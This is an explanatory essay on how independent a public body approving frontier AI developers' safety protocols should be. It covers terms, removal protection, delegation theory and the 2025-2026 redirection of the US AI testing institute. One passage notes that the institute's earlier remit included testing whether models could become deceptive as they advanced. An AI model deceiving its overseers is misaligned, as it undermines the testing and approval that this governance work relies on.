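# Political independence of bodies that would approve AI safety protocols

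## What approval means and what makes a body independent

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write their own rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release, called safety protocols or safety frameworks. Under several proposals, a public body would have to approve a developer's protocol before the developer could go ahead. The companies would have reason to put pressure on that body, as would presidents and ministers who want a strong AI industry or fear a dangerous one. Political independence is a body's ability to decide cases without direction, or fear of reprisal, from a president, minister or legislature. A 2026 essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reports that four in five American adults want government to regulate AI safety, and argues that writers on AI governance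 have thought too little about how a regulator should be built.

### From writing a protocol to approving it

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes on AI safety protocols and finds the same core in all of them. The developer names the severe harms it means to prevent, tests its models for abilities that could cause them, applies safeguards, and publishes the protocol, often with redactions. Most also include security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tiers of acceptable risk, and a review at least once a year. The US state bills cover a narrow set of large-scale harms: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control and, in most of the bills, loss of control over the model.

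At present, the developer's own employees decide whether a model meets the protocol's conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule for models that reach a threshold of dangerous ability. The company must not release such a model, or use it internally on a large scale, until the "appropriate governance function", which is part of the company, finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

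Public bodies can take several roles in this process, which are easily confused. Suppose a developer's protocol allows the release of a model with some skill in biology as long as a filter blocks most dangerous requests. A tester measures what the model can do with and without the filter and reports the result. An adviser may tell the developer that the filter seems too weak, but the developer can ignore the advice. An auditor checks that the developer ran the tests and installed the filter it promised, so a developer that keeps a weak promise still passes the audit. An approver decides whether the promise itself is good enough, and the developer may not proceed if it isn't.

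Legislators have so far been more willing to require audits than approval. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires third-party assessment, according to CSIS, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to retain a licensed auditor but not to act on the auditor's recommendations.

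Approval can also apply to different things. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers legal clearance for training a model, for releasing its weights, and for letting customers use it through an online interface. One of its analogies is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design separately from the manufacture of copies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual route in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case for each, and eventually wait for a regulator's consent. The choice affects independence because a body that clears every model faces political pressure at each launch, when one firm's revenue depends on the decision, while a body that reviews protocols once a year faces that pressure on a schedule.

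The central step in enforced self-regulation is approval of a protocol that the firm wrote itself. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this arrangement in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) as a middle way between detailed government rules and trust in companies. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, develops it step by step. The government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. The company then pays for its own inspection unit, and government inspectors check that the unit is independent and tough. If managers overrule the unit, its director must tell the agency or face prosecution. Violating the approved rules is illegal.

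This leaves the approver with a lot of discretion. Ayres and Braithwaite oppose uniform rules because a standard that one firm can meet cheaply may lead another to risk the penalty instead. They would let the agency ask more of firms with lower costs. That makes economic sense, but it also makes favouritism hard to spot, since a lenient ruling for a president's ally could look like an adjustment for the firm's costs. Their partial remedy is for the legislature to bind the agency in advance. Congress might, for instance, forbid a mine-safety agency to approve any company's rules that offer no better safety than existing law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a similar arrangement in which a federal regulator sets minimum standards for the frameworks that developers publish.

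### Who holds which power now

No public body in the United States or Britain has statutory power to approve a frontier developer's safety protocol. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approval regulation, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of the RAND research institute, Jason Matheny, told the US Senate that they supported licensing. It also notes that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences conditional on risk management and testing before release. Congress did not enact their proposal.

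The federal government now works through voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a window for government review before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes both as "voluntary in form". *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, but it used export controls, which govern foreign access and include no test of whether a protocol is adequate.

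The Commerce Department also houses the US institute, which tests AI models under agreements with their developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It gives developers feedback on their models, but Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed it. Britain's AI Security Institute, the UK institute, is larger and better funded but also lacks direct regulatory powers. In CSIS's comparison, the duties that recur across the states are to write and publish a protocol and to assess and reduce risks, and they do not include waiting for a public body's consent.

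Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration goes much further than evaluation by the UK institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the institute's evaluations with the agency's regime for medical devices that use AI. By early 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,250 such devices, and it can order a recall, require new labels or withdraw an authorization.

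### Independence from whom

A body can be politically independent without being independent of industry. A board of company executives might be entirely independent of the president but useless as a check on the companies, while an agency controlled by a minister could be harsh to them. In practice, political and industry pressure often occur together. Transformer's account of the Anthropic decision in June includes business leaders among the people competing to influence the president. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, critics of the US institute's move towards the White House fear that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. A company that can't persuade the testers may still persuade the politician who employs them. Insulating an approver from politics prevents this, but companies can still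 try to influence the approver directly.

### The tools of insulation

Lawmakers have a fairly standard set of tools for making a body independent. Fixed terms help members resist pressure when the government changes, since a member with four years left keeps the seat under a new president. They work less well if they are renewable, because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop one president from filling the whole board at once.

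Neither gives a body much independence without for-cause removal protection, the rule that a president may dismiss a member only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. This protection removes the threat of dismissal over a pending case. Without it, a seven-year term is only the longest a member can stay. Most US commissions have lacked this protection since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

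Party-balance laws guard against packing by capping the number of members from any one party, commonly at three out of five. The cap also ensures that a couple of members from outside the majority party have access to the body's files and a motive to object in public. A president can weaken this safeguard by leaving the other party's seats empty.

Separate funding, whether from fees or a multi-year appropriation, protects a body from losing its budget after an unwelcome decision. But if only a handful of developers pay the fees, the body depends less on Congress and more on the firms it judges. The US institute has neither kind of funding. According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million for it, but House members who tried to move towards that figure in another bill faced a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Expiry dates can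 have a similar effect to annual budgets. ARI's whole plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and a regulator nearing that date would have reason to avoid offending legislators.

Independence also depends on who controls staffing. Commissioners would vote largely on what their engineers told them, so a ministry that can hire, transfer or dismiss the engineers can change decisions without replacing or pressuring any commissioner. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the US institute. A body with legal control of its own staff could have refused the transfers.

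The remaining tools put the body's findings and reasons on record. A minister cannot suppress a finding that the body has a right to publish. A duty to give written reasons helps protect against private political instructions. An official who is told to approve a protocol must still write down the evidence that supports it, and outsiders can compare that account with the test results. Court review helps enforce this duty, because a judge can set aside a decision that has no lawful basis. But it probably works better against politically motivated refusals than against politically motivated approvals. A developer that is refused approval can sue at once and has the money to do it, whereas a citizen who thinks an approval is too lax may struggle to show a court that it harmed them personally.

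Openness also slows approval. Braithwaite cites figures from 1973, when the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve construction permits for nuclear plants if only the applicant took part, and 29 months if an outside party had full standing. Several generations of AI models would be released in 29 months, so an approver that wanted both public participation and speed would need strict deadlines.

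### How long staggered terms hold

The protection that terms give can be estimated roughly. On a commission of five members with evenly staggered seven-year terms, one seat falls vacant every 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 years. A new president's first vacancy therefore comes within the first 1.4 years in office, depending on where in the cycle the inauguration falls. The third appointment, which makes a majority, comes two intervals later, between 2.8 and 4.2 years into the presidency. If the inauguration is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle, about six presidents in seven will reach that third appointment within a four-year term.

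A president has to wait longer to appoint a majority when a body has more seats and longer terms. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, so a seat opens every two years and a president makes a fourth appointment only after six to eight years. These figures assume that nobody leaves early and that the Senate confirms each nominee at once. They also leave out sitting members who already agree with the president. If two of the five sitting commissioners share the president's views, replacing one of the other three is enough for a majority.

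If the president can remove members at will, the 2.8 to 4.2 years shrink to the time it takes to dismiss members and fill their seats. Dismissal can take a day and confirmation some months, but the president may not need to wait for confirmation. If three of the five members oppose the president's policy and are dismissed, the other two can start deciding cases the same day, provided the quorum rule lets two members act.

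A president can also influence a commission through its chair, even when the members are protected from removal. In many commissions the president may choose the chair from among the sitting members, and so may be able to name a new one on the first day in office. The chair typically runs the staff and sets the agenda. In a body that approves safety protocols, this is a large share of the power, because the chair can block a developer by never bringing its protocol to a vote, or favor an ally by scheduling its protocol first.

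### Independence on paper and in practice

A body's formal independence depends on its members' terms, the rules for removing them, its funding and its reporting lines. Its independence in practice is how far it decides without outside direction, and the two can differ. Commissioners with every legal protection may still do as the president wishes because they share the president's politics or want a job in the next cabinet. Ministers may also leave an unprotected office alone for years because they have found no reason to interfere.

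The Associated Press report describes the US institute as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it is hard to find a legal basis for that description. The institute is part of a larger Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and no statute sets out its duties. In 2026 the administration intervened in the institute several times without needing to change the law. The White House removed its new director after four days in April, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models in June. By November, ABC News reported, officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

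The institute seems to have kept some freedom in its technical work. Two people familiar with it told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it had since its founding under President Biden. That freedom is useful for a tester, but an approver in the same legal position could run equally careful tests and still lose its director just before a decision.

A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the institute's role into statute. According to Transformer, this should help insulate the institute from political influence. It would be harder for officials to abolish or neglect the institute, but unless the statute also set rules for the director's term and removal, the White House could dismiss the next director as quickly as it dismissed the one in April.

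## Theoretical arguments for and against insulating the approver

Protecting a director from dismissal makes sense only if politicians would otherwise decide cases badly. They might do so if they ignore harm that would occur after they leave office. Suppose that releasing a model brings an immediate benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 400. The expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so an approver who counts all of it would refuse. If only a quarter of that loss would fall within the deciding official's term, an official who counts only that part would weigh 10 against 5 and approve.

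Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that democratic politicians have little incentive to pursue policies that will succeed only after the next election, because they hold power for a limited time. The obvious remedy is to give the decision to someone with a longer term. But the best-known theoretical case for delegation starts from a different problem, which arises even if officials care about the whole future.

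### Credible commitment

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) studies what happens when people act on what they expect the government to do later. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the sensible policy, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Only a law against building would have prevented this. The government makes the best choice at every date, given what has already happened, and still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

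Approval of safety protocols could go wrong in the same way, because a developer decides how much to spend on safeguards before the approver rules. Suppose a weak protocol reduces the expected loss from 20 to 8. Once the model is finished, even a far-sighted official would approve the protocol, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the remaining loss, and society would gain 2. If the developer had been sure that the official would reject the weak protocol, it would have spent 6 on a better one. If the better protocol cut the expected loss to 1, society would have gained 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. Approving the weak protocol is reasonable once the model is finished, but developers who can predict the approval have no reason to spend more on safeguards.

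Suppose that improving a weak protocol costs the developer 6 and a refusal costs it 10. Assume also that an improved protocol is certain to pass and that the approver will refuse a weak one unless a politician reverses the decision. If the chance of a reversal is *p*, submitting the weak protocol has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *p*). The developer improves the protocol only if this is more than 6, so only if *p* is below 40%. Politicians could therefore do damage without overruling anyone, because a well-connected firm will keep its weak protocol if it believes it has an even chance of getting a refusal reversed.

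Delegation is supposed to bring *p* down. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. The ideal banker's extra dislike is large but finite, because a banker who cared only about inflation would let employment swing too much after a big economic shock. The same limit applies to an AI approver. In the first example, a short-term official who multiplied every harm by four would count the loss as 4 × 5 = 20 and make the right decision. If the same official had a long term and counted the whole loss, the multiplier would rule out any release with an expected loss above 2.5, even though the benefit is 10. Long terms and unusually cautious appointees each correct for short-sightedness, so combining them may correct too much.

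Majone extended the argument to regulators. A legislature can't bind its successors, so its promises about regulation lack credibility unless it delegates regulation to a body outside ordinary politics. Public utilities are his main case. Once a company has built a network that it can't use for anything else, politicians may be tempted to force its prices below cost, and a company that foresees this won't invest. Nearly thirty US states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and Majone cites a historical account in which they did so to stop cities from imposing such prices. In 1994, Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied the same problem by comparing telecommunications regulators.

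Utility investors fear that the government will become harsher after they have spent their money, so they have a reason to demand an independent regulator. In AI approval, by contrast, the worry is mostly that the government will become more lenient, and the developers who would gain from leniency lack that reason to demand independence.

Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, raise the more basic objection that time inconsistency is an argument for a fixed rule, which a technical office could apply without an independent central bank. By the same reasoning, Congress could forbid the release of any model above a stated level of risk and leave the measurement to a Commerce Department office. This would be a good answer if the permitted risk could be stated in terms that an office could apply mechanically. At present nobody can do that, so somebody has to use judgement,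 and it matters who employs that person.

Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, points out that delegation makes a policy more credible only if the delegate isn't prone to the same reversals as the politician and the politician has no opportunity to influence the delegate. A US president who can dismiss commissioners at will has that opportunity. Jamison (2026), in *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*, argues that removal protection was only one source of stability. Congress still defines each agency's powers, agencies still need time to change their rules, and courts still review the result. This is a fair point about the general rules investors rely on, but it applies less to approval, because an official can clear a single protocol without changing any rule, and courts are a weak check on lenient decisions.

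### Political uncertainty

Politicians also insulate agencies for reasons that have little to do with good policy. In a 1989 essay, the political scientist Terry Moe started with interest groups that have just won a political fight and know they may lose the next one. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the essay, such groups want detailed legislation, professional staff who will resist interference, few political appointees and court-like procedures. They know these features make an agency clumsier, but they accept this because their opponents may soon be in power and could easily redirect a flexible agency.

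The losing side usually has a say in the law too. It asks for rights of appeal, opportunities for delay, "objective" assessments of each decision's consequences, and ways for politicians to influence the agency. Presidents then add controls of their own. The resulting agency suits nobody, and Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

A Congress that feared a catastrophe and expected to lose its majority might write specific tests into the statute creating an AI approver, so that a later administration couldn't drop them. Developers might give up their opposition in return for the right to appeal every refusal and a required estimate of each refusal's economic cost. The approver would then be hard to redirect, but it would also have to keep running tests that newer models had made useless. Detailed legislation may be the most dependable protection against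 a hostile president, but it may also do the most harm because AI changes within months.

Moe's account is a weak justification for insulating agencies because it explains why governments do so but gives no reason to think they should. A government that wanted few limits on AI would have the same motive to insulate the approver as one that wanted many. It could appoint lenient commissioners for long terms, and they could keep approving weak protocols after voters had elected a stricter government.

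The founders of an agency can't always insulate it. Howell and Lewis (2002) observe that presidents who can't persuade Congress to create an agency often create one themselves. An agency that begins this way, as the US institute did, has little protection when the presidency changes hands.

### Democratic accountability

The main case for political control comes from *Presidential Administration* (2001), which Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote after working in the Clinton White House. Her argument is about good government, whereas the Supreme Court's version of the accountability argument is constitutional.

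Kagan observes that most regulatory policy depends on value judgements, which agency experts have no democratic mandate or special skill to make. She then asks who has the best claim to make them. Career staff don't face voters, interest groups represent small constituencies, and the members of congressional committees are rarely typical of the country. A president needs the support of a national electorate, both to win elections and to get anything done between them. Voters also know who the president is, which makes it easier for them to assign blame. Kagan concludes that presidential control makes agencies more accountable than any alternative, especially if the president exercises it in public.

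Her starting point clearly holds for AI. Engineers might be able to estimate the 5% in the example, but they aren't trained to judge whether a country should run a 5% risk of a disaster in return for a benefit of 10, or how to count harm to people who have no share in the benefit. Tucker adds in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that voters can't remove unelected officials who get such questions wrong, and that courts can't make up for this.

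But Kagan's argument supports only limited presidential control over approvals. She thinks presidents should stay out of purely scientific findings. She also rejects any presidential role in adjudication, where an agency decides the case of a particular person or firm, because the procedures there exist to protect that party from abuse. A ruling on one developer's protocol is much closer to adjudication than to general policy. By her reasoning, a president could help decide how much risk any developer may take, but shouldn't decide whether OpenAI's protocol meets that standard.

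Critics have asked whether Kagan's limits on presidential control would hold. Kagan acknowledged that presidents might push agencies beyond the law or ignore expert advice, but thought there were enough safeguards. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) argues that President Trump's first term proved her right about the benefits of presidential control and wrong about its risks. Pierce (2026), in a symposium on Kagan's article, begins with a long discussion of adjudication, which Kagan covered in only a few paragraphs.

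Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, defends some insulation while accepting nearly all the premises of an argument against it. He assumes that policy should follow the majority's wishes, that presidents respond to voters and agencies don't, and that agencies have no advantage in expertise. Even so, he finds that a majority of voters is usually better off if agencies have some insulation, because presidents' preferences may match the typical voter's on average, but an individual president's almost never do.

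Some invented figures illustrate this. On a scale of strictness, the typical voter wants 50, presidents alternate between wanting 40 and 60, and an insulated agency always wants 60. If either the president or the agency has full control, policy is always 10 away from what the voter wants. If they share control equally, policy is 50 under the lax president and 60 under the strict one, so the average distance falls to 5. The agency's fixed position helps because it offsets the president who errs in the other direction.

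Stephenson's result favours moderate insulation, but less of it as the agency's own bias grows or where a majority may need sudden and dramatic changes of policy. The second condition matters a great deal for AI, because a new model could turn out to be far more dangerous than its predecessors, or a feared danger could turn out to be small. In either case, a body that moved policy only halfway towards the new government's position would make only half the change needed.

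### Reputation and the fear of visible errors

Real officials care how their decisions look, unlike the approver discussed so far, who has only a fixed policy preference. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter is the best-known author on this subject, and his main case is drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. If the agency approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and the press can find the official who signed the approval. If it delays a good drug, patients may die without learning that it could have saved them. An official who wants to protect their reputation will therefore worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one.

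Kagan treats this concern for reputation mostly as a strength, because she thinks agency heads want to be known for the impartial use of expertise more than presidents do. But it can also lead to bad refusals. If the chance of disaster in the invented example were reduced to 1%, the expected loss would be only 4, and release would leave society better off by 6. An approver whom the public blames for disasters but never credits for benefits would count only the expected loss and refuse.

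Moving the decision from an elected official to an independent body might replace approvals that ignore later harm with refusals that ignore present benefit. A president who approves too little may suffer politically in a weak economy, and one who approves a useful model can claim some of the credit, but a safety commission has neither incentive to approve.

Delay would probably be more visible in AI than in medicine, though. A few wealthy developers would own the delayed models, and they could show the public what a model does and tell millions of customers who was delaying it. Harm from a model may also be harder to trace than harm from a drug. If criminals used several models to plan an attack, investigators might never establish that any one approval had been a mistake.

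Officials also learn slowly from rare disasters. Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* models how political actors learn from such events before taking steps that are hard to reverse, such as approving a risky new product. Suppose that an approver wrongly clears ten models, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so this lax approver would probably have a clean record. A stricter approver who refused all ten would have angered their developers, with no disaster to show that the refusals were justified. Concern for its reputation might well make an approver lenient until the first serious accident and inclined to refuse afterwards.

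### What carries over from monetary policy

Central banks are the usual model for an insulated regulator, which raises the question of how much AI approval resembles setting interest rates. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed tests for when a democracy should delegate a decision to an independent body. The tests in his slides *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023) include broadly settled public preferences about the purpose, a problem of credible commitment, and no big choices about distribution or fundamental values. The legislature should also set a clear objective whose achievement people can monitor. Money and Banking's summary of his criteria, *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, adds that the policy regime should be reasonably stable and that the mandate should preferably have one goal.

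AI approval meets the commitment test, for the reasons the developer's 40% calculation illustrates. It only partly meets the test of settled preferences. Broad public support for AI safety regulation is weak evidence of how much safety American voters would choose if it meant slower medical research or a smaller lead over China. People who agree that catastrophes are bad can still disagree completely about these large value choices.

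The biggest difference between a central bank and an AI approver is that the approver lacks a measurable objective. A central bank with an inflation target gets new price data every month, and anyone can see whether it is missing the target. The approver mainly aims to prevent events that may never have happened before. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with excellent decisions, reckless decisions that happened to cause no disaster, and needless refusals.

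Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes numerical indicators based on bank regulation, though for AI models that developers use internally. One indicator adds up the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by their independence and their access. Before the weighting for independence, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0, and an hour of questioning it through an ordinary interface counts as 0.2. Mehta calls these access weights "illustrative placeholders". Because the score measures effort rather than safety, a legislature could use it to check whether the approver had insisted on serious testing, but not whether it had made the right decision.

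The lack of an agreed measure also weakens the protection a statute can provide. Tucker argues that a specific objective stops politicians from changing policy through appointments, because a new appointee has to pursue the same goal as the last one. An instruction to prevent "unreasonable" risk would do little to constrain a new appointee, so whoever appointed the commissioners would largely determine the policy.

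Speed is another difficulty. Mehta would calibrate AI safeguards over weeks to a few quarters, whereas bank regulators take several years. A risk limit that a legislature carefully debated might rest on outdated assumptions by the time it took effect. The approver would then have to reinterpret the limit, and frequent reinterpretation amounts to setting policy.

Debelle and Fischer distinguish between goal independence, where a body chooses what to aim for, and instrument independence, where it chooses only how to reach a goal that someone else has set. They doubt that a central bank isolated from politics should settle the trade-off between inflation and recession, and they want central banks to have a clear mandate and to answer for their performance. For AI, the accountability and commitment arguments both fit an arrangement in which elected politicians set the acceptable level of risk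 and an insulated body applies it to each protocol. The division would be less clear than in central banking, because the choice of a test for dangerous biological skills can determine how much risk the country actually accepts. Politicians would have to revisit the acceptable level of risk often, perhaps every year, without reopening decisions about individual firms.

### Misuse of the approver's own power

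The case for insulation assumes that politicians would press the approver to be too lenient, but they might also want it to be harsh on a particular company. In the invented example, a refusal leaves the developer 10 worse off, so an official who can threaten refusal can extract concessions worth almost that much, whether or not they concern safety. The official might want the developer to stop criticising the government, hire an ally or change what its model tells users about the president. Kagan saw a similar danger in prosecutions of particular firms, where politics can descend to "personal favors and vendettas".

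The threat of withholding approval may be enough to pressure a developer. An approver can keep asking for more tests instead of recording a bad reason for refusing, and a developer delayed by a few months may lose its lead. The Commerce Department already has some power of this kind through the export controls it used against Anthropic, and a general approval law would extend the government's reach to releases within the United States.

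Insulating the approver makes it harder for a president to order a vendetta against a company, but the commissioners could still pursue one themselves. Commissioners appointed by one party could keep obstructing a company after that party lost office, and for-cause protection would make it hard for a new president to remove them. A developer with influence over the approver might also use that influence to hold back a rival, which is one form of capture. Court review offers a refused developer some help, but a ruling that takes two years would come too late for a model that competitors overtook in six months.

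The best protection is probably to limit what the approver can vary from case to case. It would apply the same published thresholds to every developer, decide by a fixed deadline and explain each refusal in writing. Thresholds would still have to change as models improved. To make it harder for officials to aim a new requirement at one company, a statute could require that changes apply to all developers at once and, except in an emergency, not to applications already received.

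## How the US institute was redirected, 2025 to 2026

The US institute had almost none of the protections described so far. President Biden created it by executive order in 2023, and Congress never gave it a statute of its own. His successor could therefore redirect it by changing its mission, leadership or published output, without changing any law. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the Trump administration changed all three and also began placing the institute's staff under the supervision of White House officials.

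### An office without a statute

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Biden's order put the institute in charge of federal work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer on 7 February 2024, according to a notice from the law firm Akin Gump, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

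Under Kelly, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, announced that the institute would also suggest safety improvements to both companies.

People in the industry could see that the institute was vulnerable. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that after Donald Trump won the 2024 election with a pledge to repeal Biden's order, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of others pressed Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Congress did not do so. A tester that can't stop a release is little burden to developers, and they can point to its results when customers ask about safety, so their support for the institute is poor evidence that they would support a body that could refuse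 them approval.

### Threatened cuts and new wording in early 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. Kelly, its director, left on 5 February, and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) noted that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump open. The following week, the administration attended an international AI summit in Paris without inviting anyone from the institute. Axios (2025) reported this alongside Vice President Vance's remark at the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

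The administration then came close to dismissing staff on a large scale. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that the institute would be "gutted". The institute was unusually exposed because it was new. Federal employees are far easier to dismiss during the probationary period after they join. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) points out that virtually all of the institute's staff were still in that period.

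The large cuts did not happen that month or the next. In early March, according to Axios (2025), NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number first reported. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run semiconductor manufacturing subsidies, and none were technical staff. The government's personnel office had meanwhile added a paragraph to its memo on probationary staff to clarify that it was not directing agencies to fire them. By 6 March, the Foundation for American Innovation had written that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have helped prevent the large cuts. Fortune (2025) noted that he had praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier.

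In March, NIST revised the agreement that outside organisations sign when they join the institute's research consortium. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a WIRED report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content comes from. It added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and it wanted one working group to develop testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

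The documented change concerned only the terms for outside partners, though some later accounts make it sound like a ban on the word "safety" inside the institute. It may have reached further in practice, because Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well. It is not certain who wrote the new wording. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit EleutherAI, one of the partners, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". WIRED could not establish whether the White House had taken part, or whether the wording would affect much of the research. Biderman also said she wasn't surprised that the institute had needed to rewrite its plan to survive. If she was right, the administration may have got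 a new research agenda without giving a detailed order, because the institute's managers knew how easily they could lose their staff.

### The renaming of June 2025

Lutnick openly changed the institute's mission on 3 June 2025, when he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had no power to limit anyone.

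The tasks assigned with the new name matter more than the rhetoric. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of rival countries and look for backdoors in the rival systems. It would also represent the United States abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

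The last task would be hard to reconcile with a power of approval, because an office that argues in Brussels for lighter rules on American models would find it awkward to rule that one of those models was too dangerous to release. The list of risks had also changed. Under Biden, according to WIRED's report, the institute's remit included finding out whether models could become deceptive and dangerous as they advanced. The 2025 list did not mention this, although "such as" indicated that the list was not exhaustive.

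People who wanted the institute to survive took the announcement calmly. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by ARI, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". For the next ten months, the institute seemed largely to continue that mission. It published an evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, covering their security weaknesses, and later asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

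However, the institute's parent agency, NIST, was short of permanent leaders. A week after the renaming, Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told NIST's outside advisers that the institute would stay where it was. Burkhardt was the acting director of NIST, and six of the seven managers on his slide of leadership changes held acting posts. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced that the engineer Arvind Raman had been confirmed as its permanent director. A permanent director might not have protected the institute, but an acting director usually has less standing to argue with a cabinet secretary.

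### Burns, Fall and the testing agreements

The White House removed Collin Burns as the institute's director after four days in April 2026. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer relays a view that the administration's antipathy towards the company was part of the reason. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the administration had responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. A conflict of interest doesn't explain very well why Burns was removed so soon. A government might reasonably hesitate to put a former employee of one developer in charge of testing all of them, but whoever hired Burns presumably knew where he had worked.

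Chris Fall took over the same month. At about that time, Lutnick also began to share control of the institute. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that roughly six months before October, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it with him. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The reporting line had therefore begun to shift well before the change became public.

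The testing programme grew in the meantime. In May the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Fall said at the time that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI.

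Before the end of the month, the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. Nothing suggests that the agreements had ended. But they were the only rules governing these tests, so the deletion would make it harder for outsiders to tell who was right if a developer and the institute later disagreed about how much access the testers should have.

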